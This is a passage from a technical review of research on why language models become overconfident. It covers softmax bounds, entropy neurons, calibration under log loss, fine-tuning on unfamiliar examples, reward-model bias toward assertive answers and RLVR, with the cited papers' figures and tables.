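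A bounded output can also be badly wrong. Naim and colleagues trained small transformers to predict the next value of a function from examples in the prompt. When the true values left the training range, the predictions levelled off at fixed limits. For straight-line functions, the mean squared error rose from 0.000009 to 27 when the range of the coefficients was ten times wider. Models trained without the final normalisation had no such limit, but their error still rose to 36. The bound explains the levelling off, but it isn't the only reason the predictions were wrong.

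Attention may cause part of the problem. It lets each token's vector take in information from other tokens, using weights that also come from a softmax. As the query moved outside the training range, the gap between the two highest attention scores grew, much as the logit gap does in Hein and colleagues' proof. At nine times the training range, the first layer was effectively using fewer than two positions in the prompt. But flattening the attention weights didn't restore accuracy, so their concentration can't be the whole explanation. These models also took numbers as inputs, which, unlike words, can be scaled up.

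### When unfamiliar inputs share a direction with familiar ones

If an unfamiliar input and a familiar one produce the same final hidden vector, they get the same logits and the same confidence, because the output layer receives only that vector. This follows from the formula for the logits, but it is a conjecture that such matches happen often enough to explain overconfidence on unfamiliar text.

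In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) provide some of the most direct evidence. They gave Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B about 12,300 factual sentences to complete, such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of". They then sorted the wrong answers by how much each one depended on the subject's name, which they measured by blocking attention to the name and recording how far the output probabilities shifted. If the shift was larger than the average for right answers, they classed the error as "associated". For example, a model might answer "Chicago" because the training text often mentions Obama and Chicago together.

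The table shows how well three scores separated each kind of error from right answers, as error AUROCs.

| Score | Llama, associated | Llama, other errors | Mistral, associated | Mistral, other errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |
| Classifier trained on last hidden vectors | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |

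The models' confidence did not separate associated errors from right answers, and the hidden vectors of the two groups overlapped substantially. So wrong answers can share internal directions with right ones.

But most of these errors concerned familiar subjects. Cheang and colleagues used Wikipedia page views as a rough measure of how often a subject appears in training text. For the most viewed subjects, 14% of Llama's answers were associated errors and 34% were other errors. For the least viewed, the shares were 1% and 94%. Errors about obscure subjects were therefore mostly of the kind that confidence detects well. The hidden vectors for those errors clustered together, away from those for right answers, probably because an unknown name adds little information and the wording of the sentence dominates the vector. This separation counts against the conjecture, at least for obscure names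 in ordinary sentences.

The sorting method probably exaggerates the contrast. Blocking the name can shift a sharply peaked set of probabilities further than a flat one, so the method tends to label confident errors as associated. The AUROCs also don't show whether the models were calibrated on obscure subjects. Their confidence there could be lower than on right answers and still be much too high.

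Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for an internal signal of unfamiliarity. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a hidden vector down into a few active components from a large learned set. In two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, they found "known" components that were active almost only on the names of players, films, songs and cities for which the model could give correct facts, and "unknown" components that were active almost only on names for which it couldn't. They checked this with the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The "unknown" components were more active on these titles and the "known" components were less active.

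When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the "unknown" component in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, the model refused almost every question about unknown names, and also refused one about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the "known" component made it invent facts about a player who doesn't exist, although it reduced refusals only slightly overall. The experiment shows that a model with one fixed set of weights can represent whether a name is familiar. If an unfamiliar name happens to activate the "known" component, the model might therefore answer as if it had the facts. The experiment doesn't show how often this happens naturally, because the added vectors were about twice as long as the model's own hidden vectors. Ferrando and colleagues also measured refusals rather than probabilities.

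### Neurons that regulate confidence

A transformer can also lower its confidence just before the output. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) studies "entropy neurons" in the last layer. These neurons have large output weights but hardly change any logit directly, because they write to directions in which the output vectors have almost no component. In GPT-2 Small, about a dozen of the 768 directions are like this.

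Entropy neurons work through the final normalisation. Suppose a hidden vector of length 10 lies entirely in directions that affect the logits, and normalisation scales it to length 64. If an entropy neuron adds a component of length 10 in a direction that doesn't affect the logits, the total length becomes √200 ≈ 14.1, and normalisation scales the useful part to only 45. Every logit shrinks by a factor of 0.71, as it would at a temperature of 1.41. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a top logit 16 above each of the others, the gap shrinks to 11.3 and confidence falls from 0.99 to 0.45, but the top token stays the same.

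To test this mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues set each neuron to its average activity and measured how much the loss changed, first with the normalisation scale free to adjust and then with it frozen. About 80% of the entropy neurons' effect went through the normalisation in GPT-2, Llama 2 7B and Phi-2, but only about 40% did in Pythia and Gemma.

One entropy neuron in GPT-2 Small slightly increased the loss when the model was right, but prevented very large losses when the model was confidently wrong. On repeated text, it also had the largest effect of the entropy neurons tested. When a 100-token passage appeared a second time, the model became very confident about each next token. Capping the neuron at its average activity from the first occurrence cut the entropy of the model's predictions by up to 70%, so the neuron's increased activity had kept the model from becoming even more confident.

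They also found "token frequency neurons", which move the output towards or away from the overall frequency of each token in the training text. Falling back on these frequencies is reasonable when the model is very uncertain, just as a weather forecaster without current data might give the seasonal average.

The experiments measured next-token prediction on ordinary text, mostly from web pages, and on repeated passages. They show that language models contain neurons that lower confidence, but they don't show that these neurons respond properly to out-of-distribution text. Training adjusts the neurons to reduce loss on training text, so they might not activate for an unfamiliar kind of error.

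Further training could also change how much entropy neurons help. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) compared base models, which have only been pretrained, with versions trained further. Both had largely the same entropy neurons, with similar weights, and the paper concludes that these neurons can't explain the difference in confidence. However, the neurons could still be less active after further training, even if their weights are similar.

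### What pretraining rewards

Pretraining minimises log loss, the negative log-likelihood of each next token. Log loss is a proper scoring rule, so it rewards calibration, but only in proportion to how often a context occurs. Suppose a model has 95% confidence on some type of question and is right 60% of the time. With two possible answers, the avoidable part of the loss (the KL divergence) is 0.56 per question. If such questions made up a tenth of the training data, correcting the confidence would lower the average loss by 0.056. If they made up a millionth, it would lower it by 0.00000056. If they never occurred, the model's confidence on them wouldn't affect the loss and would depend entirely on how the model generalises.

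The reward seems to work quite well on ordinary benchmarks. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested six base models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. ECE was between 0.04 and 0.10 for the base models, and between 0.11 and 0.42 for the versions with further training, used in their normal chat format.

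Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues included the probabilities of all four options, so these values would probably be higher if they covered only the chosen answers. If a model is overconfident by 0.20 in its top option, it must be underconfident by 0.20 in the other three combined. Averaged over the four options, the ECE can be as low as 0.10.

The same base models were poorly calibrated when they had to state a percentage for each option, with ECE between 0.17 and 0.52. This is unsurprising because log loss rewards accurate token probabilities, and a stated percentage is just another string of tokens to predict.

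### Calibration over the meaning of answers

Calibrated token probabilities don't guarantee calibrated answers, because one answer can have many wordings. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) therefore groups sampled answers by meaning, as Sem-ECE does, and uses the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence. It then examines why a model trained only to predict tokens would be calibrated in this sense.

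Their explanation has three steps. The first, which is proved, is that a model is calibrated over meanings on a set of questions if and only if no simple adjustment of its confidence values would lower its log loss there. Suppose the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.4 and "It's Paris" a probability of 0.3, so its total confidence in that meaning is 0.7, but it is right on only 60% of questions where it has this confidence. Scaling the two wordings down to 0.34 and 0.26, and raising the total probability of all other answers from 0.3 to 0.4, would lower the expected log loss by about 0.02 per question.

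The next step assumes that pretraining has already made any improvement that is easy for the model to learn. A related theorem supports this assumption under somewhat different conditions, but nobody has proved it for real language models.

The last step of the argument concerns which improvements are easy. To scale down the probability of every wording of "Paris", the model must adjust its probabilities from the first token onwards, so it needs some internal estimate of which answer it will give. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small additional circuit can make the adjustment if the model has such an estimate at every point in the answer. They don't prove that training would find this circuit, so the full argument that pretraining leads to calibration over meanings remains a conjecture, although its predictions can be tested.

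More than 650 experiments covered models from 0.5 billion to about 70 billion parameters and four sets of mathematics, trivia and factual questions. Base models that answered in a word or a sentence were nearly always well calibrated, even those with under a billion parameters. Calibration did not depend on accuracy. One of the question sets, SimpleQA, contains questions chosen because they were hard for earlier GPT models. So a model with a single fixed set of weights can get many hard questions wrong without being overconfident.

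Further training can worsen this calibration. Among three versions of Mistral-7B, the base model and a version fine-tuned with log loss were better calibrated than a version that also had preference training, which doesn't use a proper scoring rule.

Step-by-step reasoning can also make the model miscalibrated, as the theory predicts, because the model usually can't predict its final answer before working through the problem. On mathematics, base models that reasoned first became underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right on easier problems, but many samples disagreed with it. If 30 of 50 samples give the same answer, confidence is only 0.60, even if that answer is right nearly every time.

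Nakkiran and colleagues also tested the proposed mechanism more directly. They trained a small add-on to predict each Qwen2.5 base model's own distribution of answers from the question alone. Where the add-on predicted this distribution well, the model tended to be better calibrated. This result supports the mechanism but does not establish it, because it is a correlation within one model family on one set of school mathematics problems.

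Their account also suggests why language models differ from the overconfident image classifiers of 2017. Language model developers watch the loss on held-out text and stop training before it rises, while image classifier developers mostly care about accuracy and often keep training after the held-out loss starts to rise, as happened in Guo and colleagues' experiment.

### Where the guarantee ends

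The theory applies only to questions that resemble a reasonably large part of the pretraining data. It doesn't predict whether a model will be well calibrated on other questions. Nakkiran and colleagues expect that models could be poorly calibrated on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, because it isn't in-distribution in the sense their theory requires.

The training data covers these topics, since web text is full of popular myths. But log loss rewards matching the text, whether or not the text is true. If 60% of the passages on some subject repeat a myth, a model with the lowest possible loss gives the myth a probability of 0.6. It is perfectly calibrated as a predictor of text, but its top answer is wrong. More pretraining on the same text wouldn't correct this, nor would averaging many models that had learned the same frequencies.

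A model can also leave the training distribution through its own output. During pretraining it predicts the next token of existing text, but in a long answer each new token follows tokens the model produced itself, including any mistakes. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) describes earlier findings that entropy per token matches the log loss at the start of a generated text but rises above it as the text gets longer. The usual explanation is that errors accumulate. Moving away from the training text made these models less certain, the opposite of what the ReLU theorem might suggest. However, the comparison doesn't measure whether answers are correct, so a model could show this pattern and still be overconfident about the facts it states.

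## What does a fine-tuned language model fall back on when it does not know?

Pretraining hardly affects a model's confidence on questions unlike anything in its data. Fine-tuning can affect it strongly, because fine-tuning examples often require facts the pretrained model never learned. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) argue that these examples determine how the model later answers other questions beyond its knowledge. The model has difficulty learning each answer, so it learns the response that fits them best overall without depending on the question, and gives that response whenever a question is unfamiliar.

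Here, a question is "unfamiliar" only if it resembles the fine-tuning examples in style but requires knowledge that the pretrained model lacks. It is therefore in-distribution for fine-tuning but out-of-distribution for pretraining.

### The best answer that ignores the question

Kang and colleagues call this default an intelligent "blind guess" and define it as

P_unf = argmin_P Σᵢ L(P, sᵢ),

where the sum covers only the unfamiliar fine-tuning examples. P is a distribution over answers that stays the same for every question, sᵢ is the target answer or reward for example i, and L is the loss.

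With log loss, the blind guess gives each answer a probability equal to its frequency among the unfamiliar examples. If these are four-option questions whose correct letters are evenly spread, giving each letter a probability of 0.25 produces a loss of log 4 = 1.39 per question. Giving B a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each produces an average loss of 3.46, because B is wrong three times out of four. Training on unfamiliar examples can therefore lead a model to spread its probability across the answers when it doesn't know, as long as the examples' labels vary.

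Kang and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of Llama 2 7B on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. For the first model, the target answers were spread evenly across the four letters. For the second, the targets were spread evenly on familiar examples, but were half B and half C on unfamiliar ones. Both models favoured the correct letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions drifted towards 25% for each letter, and the second's towards 50% B and 50% C.

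These two defaults have very different calibration. If the correct letters in the test set are evenly spread, both models are right on about a quarter of the questions they can't answer. A model that fully reached the first default would have a confidence of 0.25, so it wouldn't be overconfident. At the second default, its confidence would be 0.50, which is overconfident by 0.25. If every unfamiliar example had been labelled B, the default confidence would be 1, which is overconfident by 0.75. All three models would be equally deterministic and start from the same pretrained weights.

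The same thing happened with free-text answers to trivia questions from TriviaQA. One model was fine-tuned with the true answer as the target for every example, and it invented answers more often as questions became less familiar. A second model had "I don't know" as the target for unfamiliar examples, and it gave that reply more often as familiarity fell. A third model had just as many "I don't know" targets, but assigned to random examples. How often it gave that reply didn't depend on how unfamiliar the question was, so which examples had that target mattered more than how many did.

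The labels therefore have to suit the particular model. Kang and colleagues counted a TriviaQA question as unfamiliar if the pretrained model got more than 6 of 12 sampled answers wrong, so fewer questions would be unfamiliar to a stronger model. They also note that their account covers questions that are entirely unfamiliar, whereas many real questions are partly familiar.

### When guessing pays

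Kang and colleagues repeated the MMLU test with reinforcement learning and added a fifth option, which was to abstain. A right answer earned +2 and a wrong one −3. In one version, abstaining also earned −3. If the model has no idea which of the four letters is right, a guess is worth

0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × (−3) = −1.75,

which is better than −3. In the other version abstaining earned 0, which is better than −1.75. The trained models behaved accordingly. On unfamiliar questions, the first increasingly guessed and the second increasingly abstained.

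More generally, an answer with probability p of being right has an expected reward of 5p − 3. If abstaining earns 0, answering is better only when p is above 0.6. If abstaining earns −3, answering is better whenever p is above 0. Unlike log loss, neither reward favours guessing evenly across the options, since always choosing B also has an expected reward of −1.75.

Reward models, which score answers so that other models can be trained on the scores, also have defaults. Kang and colleagues trained some to predict whether an answer is correct. When all the unfamiliar examples in the training data were correct answers, the reward model drifted towards rating every unfamiliar answer as correct, and when they were all incorrect, it drifted towards rating every unfamiliar answer as incorrect.

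If a reward model scores unfamiliar claims too highly, training a language model with it tends to produce more of those claims. Kang and colleagues therefore trained a reward model on data in which most unfamiliar examples had low scores. Llama 2 7B trained with this reward model wrote biographies in which 64% of the facts were true, compared with 53% for a standard reward model and 47% for supervised fine-tuning alone. For summaries of books and films, the figures were 80%, 54% and 45%, respectively.

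### Sounding sure

An invented answer can sound certain even when the model's probabilities are spread out. Suppose someone asks when an obscure bishop was born, and a model that doesn't know assigns a probability of 0.02 to each of 50 years. The decoder still has to output one of them, so the reader sees "He was born in 1874", worded just like a correct answer. The assertive tone comes from the fine-tuning examples, which state answers in plain sentences.

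Some confidence measures mix a model's confidence in its wording with its confidence in the fact. Suppose the four tokens "He was born in" have a probability of 0.99 each and the year is a single token with a probability of 0.02. The geometric mean over the five tokens is 0.45, because the four wording tokens raise it far above the probability of the year.

A model may give the reply "I don't know" a probability of 0.99, which is high confidence in a string of words but not in any fact. Researchers measuring calibration should therefore count such replies separately from wrong answers.

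Asking a model whether it knows something isn't a reliable way to find out. Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure it knew various players, films, songs and cities, and it leaned towards "yes" even for names where it had got every tested fact wrong. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (July 2026) found a milder version of this in newer models, whose stated confidence was usually lower for wrong answers than for right ones, but often still high. For DeepSeek at a low reasoning setting, average stated confidence was nearly identical for right and wrong answers.

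### Reverting to a constant

*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* reported that image classifiers' predictions often approach a constant on unfamiliar inputs. For a classifier trained with log loss, that constant is close to the frequency of each label in the whole training set. A fine-tuned language model's blind guess resembles this constant, but the guess comes from the unfamiliar fine-tuning examples alone.

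Unfamiliar inputs tend to produce a weaker signal inside the network, as in Pearce and colleagues' account. According to the paper, this is because they are a poor match for the few directions to which the trained weights respond strongly. The output then depends mostly on the constants the network adds at each layer, which together come close to the best constant prediction. Small image networks with layer normalisation showed the same pattern, so normalisation doesn't necessarily prevent it.

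This is consistent with Hein and colleagues' proof, which concerns scaled-up inputs, where the signal grows instead of shrinking. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* also describes exceptions. Digit images altered to fool a classifier produced larger internal vectors than ordinary digits did, and the predictions were further from the constant. A network that estimated people's ages from photographs reverted to the constant when the photographs were blurred, but predicted higher ages when they were covered in random specks, perhaps because it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. Confidence can therefore rise when an unfamiliar input contains more of the features the network learned to detect.

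Reversion can also produce overconfidence by itself. If 95% of the payments used to train a fraud detector were legitimate, the best constant prediction is a 95% chance that a payment is legitimate. If the detector reverts to that constant on a new kind of fraud, as the theory predicts, it will be badly wrong, giving each fraudulent payment a 95% chance of being legitimate.

An ordinary classifier also cannot revert to abstaining if abstention was never a correct label. In one experiment, a network instead predicted the reward for each action on a ten-class image task, with +1 for choosing the right class, −4 for choosing a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. The best constant prediction was −3.5 for every class and 0 for abstaining. The network abstained more often as the images became noisier, although it had not been trained on noisy images.

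### Training past the blind guess

Overfitting can make a fine-tuned model overconfident even if it initially learned to hedge from unfamiliar examples. Spreading probability evenly over four options gives a loss of 1.39 per example, but memorising the answer brings the loss close to zero. Fine-tuning datasets are often small, so a large model that sees the same questions repeatedly can memorise many of them. Training then favours near-certain answers over hedging, whether or not the model had the relevant knowledge beforehand.

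*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) found a similar sequence in accuracy. The researchers fine-tuned a model on a mixture of facts it already knew and new ones. Within one or two passes through the data, the model had learned the format and its accuracy on held-out questions peaked at 93%. As it memorised the new facts, accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points. Accuracy stayed stable when the researchers left out the new facts, so fine-tuning alone didn't cause the drop.

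*Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (Xie, Tang and colleagues, October 2026) reported a corresponding pattern in calibration. During fine-tuning on SciQ, a set of science questions, Llama 3 8B's accuracy rose only from 93.0% to 93.4%, but its ECE rose from 2.8% to 6.3%. For Qwen3-8B-Base, accuracy rose from 95.3% to 96.7% and ECE from 2.4% to 3.1%. The paper also tracked an image classifier's confidence on individual images during training, and the images with low confidence early on ended up with almost as much as the rest.

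Their remedy, EUA-Cal, keeps a frozen copy of the model from early in training and penalises the final model for moving too far from the copy's probabilities. The loss is

L = cross-entropy + α · KL(early ‖ current) + β · KL(prototype ‖ current).

The prototype term uses a second set of probabilities, based on how closely the early copy's hidden vector for a question resembles its average vector for each answer.

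Suppose the early copy gave the correct answer a probability of 0.60. Cross-entropy alone would push the fine-tuned model's probability towards 1, but with α = 0.3 and no prototype term, the loss is lowest at 0.91. If the early copy gave the correct answer 0.99, the loss is lowest at 0.998. The penalty therefore limits confidence mainly where the early copy was unsure.

Xie and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on the 2,251 school science questions in ARC-Easy's training set, then tested it on ARC-Easy and other question sets. All results are percentages.

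| Test set | ECE, ordinary fine-tuning | ECE, EUA-Cal | Accuracy, ordinary fine-tuning | Accuracy, EUA-Cal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 6.54 | 1.67 | 92.81 | 92.72 |
| SciQ | 6.72 | 2.50 | 92.43 | 92.17 |
| ARC-Challenge | 18.25 | 9.25 | 79.81 | 77.59 |
| CommonsenseQA | 25.42 | 12.48 | 72.07 | 73.11 |

If the ordinary model was overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence was its accuracy plus its ECE. That gives 99% on ARC-Easy and 97% on CommonsenseQA, so confidence hardly changed while accuracy fell by 21 points. We would expect this if determinism causes overconfidence outside the training distribution. But EUA-Cal roughly halved the calibration error on ARC-Challenge and CommonsenseQA, and its final model is just as deterministic, so the way the model was fine-tuned must account for a good part of the problem.

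After ordinary fine-tuning, ECE was 18.9 points higher on CommonsenseQA than on ARC-Easy, and with EUA-Cal it was still 10.8 points higher. Bayesian fine-tuning, which averages predictions over many possible sets of weights, is another way to try to reduce this gap.

ARC-Challenge contains the harder questions from the same collection as ARC-Easy, so that row measures difficulty more than unfamiliar subject matter. EUA-Cal also lowered accuracy there by 2.2 points. The comparison on these other question sets didn't include temperature scaling, which might have achieved some of the same improvement with far less computation.

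Calibration depended heavily on which early copy was used. With a copy from late in training, ECE on ARC-Easy was 6.64%, no better than with ordinary fine-tuning. The best copy for both ARC datasets was the pretrained model before any fine-tuning, which fits the finding that base models are often well calibrated.

### Signals for known and unknown names

A model can only fall back on a default for unfamiliar questions if some internal signal distinguishes them from familiar ones. The "known" and "unknown" components that Ferrando and colleagues found in base models are good candidates for this signal. When they removed the "unknown" component's direction from the weights of the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, the model refused far fewer questions about unknown names. Apparently, pretraining supplied the signal and fine-tuning connected it to refusals. That would explain how Kang and colleagues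 could teach a model to say "I don't know" to the right questions.

Ferrando and colleagues also traced part of the mechanism. Later layers normally attend to the vector for a name to retrieve facts about it. Strengthening the "unknown" component reduced this attention, even for names the model knew.

More recent work suggests that the signal is graded. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) separated common names from obscure but real ones in a Gemma 2 model with an AUROC of 0.993. However, the direction that best detected unfamiliar names was not the one that controlled whether the model made things up, so detecting the signal may not be enough to correct the model.

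Recognising a name is also different from knowing a particular fact about it. A model may have read a lot about a footballer without learning where he was born. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) therefore treats the signal as a measure of familiarity, not of truth. When Ferrando and colleagues looked for a component that predicted wrong answers in an older chat model, Gemma 2B, the best one predicted them with an AUROC of only 0.73. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) cites work by Lindsey and colleagues that found "known answer" features which produce hallucinations when they activate wrongly. This could easily happen when a model recognises a name but doesn't know the fact it was asked for.

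### Certain and wrong despite knowing the answer

Language models sometimes give confident wrong answers even when they know the right ones. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) tested three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on TriviaQA and Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. It counted a model as knowing an answer if the model gave that answer six times out of six. It then changed the text before the question, for example by adding an instruction to be accurate. The models gave wrong answers to 4% to 14% of the questions they knew. Llama 3.1 8B, for instance, had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but switched to the Arctic fox after a request to be truthful.

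One test of whether the models knew the answers was to adjust their internal vectors in a direction associated with right answers. On TriviaQA, this corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on questions whose answers the models knew, but only 5% to 7% of those on questions the models had always got wrong.

Between 9% and 43% of the errors on known questions were "high-certainty", depending on the model, the dataset and the measure of certainty. These errors tended to recur when the prompt changed. On Natural Questions, with certainty measured by token probability, the sets of high-certainty errors under two different prompts overlapped by 26% to 41%, compared with 5% to 14% for random sets of errors of the same size.

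The threshold for "high certainty" could be low, though, because it was whatever value best separated right answers from wrong ones. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper on the same effect, it was only 0.5 for Mistral 7B, and the model's certainty was above that threshold in about 20% of its errors on known questions. For the version fine-tuned to follow instructions, certainty was above 0.9 in about 20% of such errors, which is much more worrying.

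The percentages are also shares of errors rather than of all answers. For the base version of Mistral, high-certainty errors occurred on roughly 1% of the questions it knew in TriviaQA and 4% in Natural Questions. Even a calibrated model would make some errors like these. They are a serious problem for any system that relies on low confidence to catch mistakes, but they don't show that the model is overconfident on average. They also occur on familiar questions, so unfamiliar inputs can't explain them.

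Larger models still make mistakes even when they can recall the facts they need. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* tested models on choosing between two candidates and, separately, on the two facts needed to decide. GPT-5.2 at a high reasoning setting chose wrongly on 6% of the 2,546 questions for which it got both facts right, and on 37% of the 362 for which it got only one right. It got neither fact right for 17 questions and chose wrongly on 8 of them, about as many as guessing would produce.

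A model can also be nearly certain of a wrong answer when it lacks the relevant knowledge. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examines eight wrong answers to which a model gave a probability of at least 0.97. For the obscure facts among them, such as the year the University of San Diego was founded, the right answer was not among the 50 most likely candidates at any layer. A model trained with log loss should spread its probability over many years when it doesn't know the right one. The paper attributes such errors to the training that turns a base model into an assistant, though eight selected cases can't show how often they occur.

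## Why do preference training and reinforcement learning raise confidence?

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known evidence that post-training, which turns a pretrained model into an assistant, can damage calibration. It shows reliability diagrams for GPT-4 before and after post-training on the same subset of MMLU questions, with confidence read from the probabilities of the letters A to D. The pretrained model was highly calibrated, but its calibration was much worse after post-training. The two versions were equally accurate on average on the multiple-choice exams OpenAI tried. Both ran with fixed weights, so determinism can't explain the difference in calibration.

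The diagrams don't show which part of post-training made calibration worse. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues checked whether the chat format was responsible by running the assistant versions of six open models with and without it. On average, post-training raised ECE by 0.13, and the chat format added another 0.03. Part of the format's effect may come from who appears to be speaking. When they showed the models an answer and asked how likely it was to be right, average confidence was 0.16 to 0.27 higher if the answer appeared as the model's own reply than if it appeared in the user's message.

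The training objective matters more. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct in three ways on the same data. Supervised fine-tuning, which uses log loss, restored good calibration. Reinforcement learning narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy only by raising accuracy. Where calibration matters, the paper recommends supervised fine-tuning over reinforcement learning and preference training. This agrees with Nakkiran and colleagues' comparison of Mistral-7B versions, in which only the preference-trained version was badly calibrated.

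### From human preferences to assured answers

Preference training starts with pairs of answers to the same prompt, in which a person has marked one answer as better. A reward model R learns to score answers by minimising

−log σ(R(chosen) − R(rejected)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ).

The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal and 0.13 when the chosen answer's score is higher by 2. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to produce answers with high scores. Whether an answer is true affects its score only to the extent that the people choosing between answers notice.

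*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites studies in which human raters were biased against expressions of uncertainty and less likely to spot factual errors in assertive text. A reward model trained on ratings like these can learn to give answers higher scores for sounding confident.

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) gave reward models two copies of the same answer, one with a random confidence score from 7 to 10 and the other with a random score from 0 to 3. The reward models consistently favoured the copy with the higher score, even when people had rejected the answer. Preference datasets rarely contain such scores, so the models had probably learned to favour confident wording and generalised this to numerical scores. Leng and colleagues also found that, on commonsense questions, language models stated a range of confidence levels before preference training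 but mostly high ones afterwards.

*One Bias After Another* (2026) found the same bias against verbal hedging. A good reward model should rank an unhedged right answer first, followed by a hedged right answer, a hedged wrong answer, and an unhedged wrong answer. All the reward models it tested preferred wrong answers without a hedge, and their accuracy dropped by an average of 22.6% when the right answer contained a hedge.

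These experiments explain why assistants sound sure, but preference training can also sharpen the token probabilities. The usual objective is the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model π₀. The best policy (distribution over answers) is then

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp(R(y)/β).

Suppose the starting model gives two answers calibrated probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the reward model scores the first 1 point higher. With β = 0.5, the odds of the first answer rise from 1.5 to 1.5 × e² ≈ 11, and its probability rises from 0.60 to 0.92. The new probability is justified only if the higher score is strong evidence that the first answer is right. If the first answer scored higher only for its more assured tone, the model becomes overconfident by 0.32.

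Leng and colleagues reduced the bias by retraining the reward model to favour high stated confidence on preferred answers and low stated confidence on rejected ones. For Llama 3 8B on school mathematics, this lowered ECE by 6.4 percentage points and raised accuracy by 2.7 percentage points compared with ordinary preference training. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) fine-tuned a model after preference training. This lowered the model's ECE from 0.195 to 0.024, while temperature scaling lowered it to 0.113. Training on a calibration loss alone brought ECE close to zero, but accuracy fell to 25%, the level of random guessing.

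### When a wrong answer costs nothing

Kalai and colleagues proposed another cause in 2025. As Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense summarise the argument, most benchmarks give zero points both for a wrong answer and for "I don't know". If a right answer earns one point, a guess with a 10% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.1. Guessing therefore always beats abstaining, and models trained for such scores learn to guess.

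*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) turns this around by giving +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −λ for a wrong answer. As with Kang and colleagues' rewards for guessing and abstaining, answering pays only if the probability p of being right is high enough:

p > λ / (1 + λ).

The threshold is 0 for λ = 0, 0.5 for λ = 1 and 0.99 for λ = 100.

However, the argument explains guessing better than it explains overconfidence. A model could guess and add "I am about 10% sure", and a grader who checks only the answer would give it the same mark as a confident guess. Penalties for wrong answers don't fully solve the problem either. With λ = 1, an answer earns the same reward whether the model's confidence is 0.55 or 0.99, so the penalty only trains the model to judge whether its confidence is above 0.5. Someone also has to choose λ, and a value suited to medical diagnosis would make a homework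 helper abstain far too often.

### Reinforcement learning with a checker

In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks each answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. A common algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of answers to each question and compares each reward rᵢ with the group's mean m and standard deviation s:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − m) / s.

If 6 of 8 answers are right, each right answer gets +0.58 and each wrong one gets −1.73. Training makes answers with positive values more likely and answers with negative values less likely. If all 8 are right, they all get zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

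Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics in this way and report that its average confidence, calculated from token probabilities, rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Positive calibration error, which counts only bins where confidence exceeds accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362. In their text, they describe these two errors as results on AIME 2024, a mathematics contest, but their results table lists them as averages over five test sets. For AIME 2024 alone, the error rose from 0.431 to 0.505.

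The rise in confidence is clearer than the rise in overconfidence. Positive calibration error is one part of ECE and so can't exceed it, yet the average ECE in the same table is only 0.248 after training. ECE also can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy. On AIME 2024, a confidence of 0.98 and an accuracy of 42.5% imply an ECE of at least 0.55, but the table lists 0.370. These figures therefore can't all describe the same measurement. Accuracy on AIME 2024 also rose by 15 percentage points, more than confidence did, so the average gap between them may have shrunk.

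Three other groups ran similar training and measured stated confidence: Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*; Lee and Lee (2026) in *RL-ARC*; and Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*. The table shows averages over mathematics tests before and after RLVR. The last column is accuracy plus ECE, which equals the average confidence if the model was overconfident in every confidence bin and is an upper limit on it otherwise.

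| Source and model | Accuracy | ECE | Average confidence, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | 46% → 57% | 0.44 → 0.37 | 0.90 → 0.95 |
| Wang and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | 59% → 64% | 0.34 → 0.32 | 0.94 → 0.96 |
| Lee and Lee, Qwen3-8B | 56% → 67% | 0.42 → 0.32 | 0.98 → 0.99 |
| Lee and Lee, Qwen2.5-7B | 41% → 57% | 0.54 → 0.40 | 0.95 → 0.97 |
| Fan and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | 44% → 71% | 0.47 → 0.20 | 0.91 → 0.91 |

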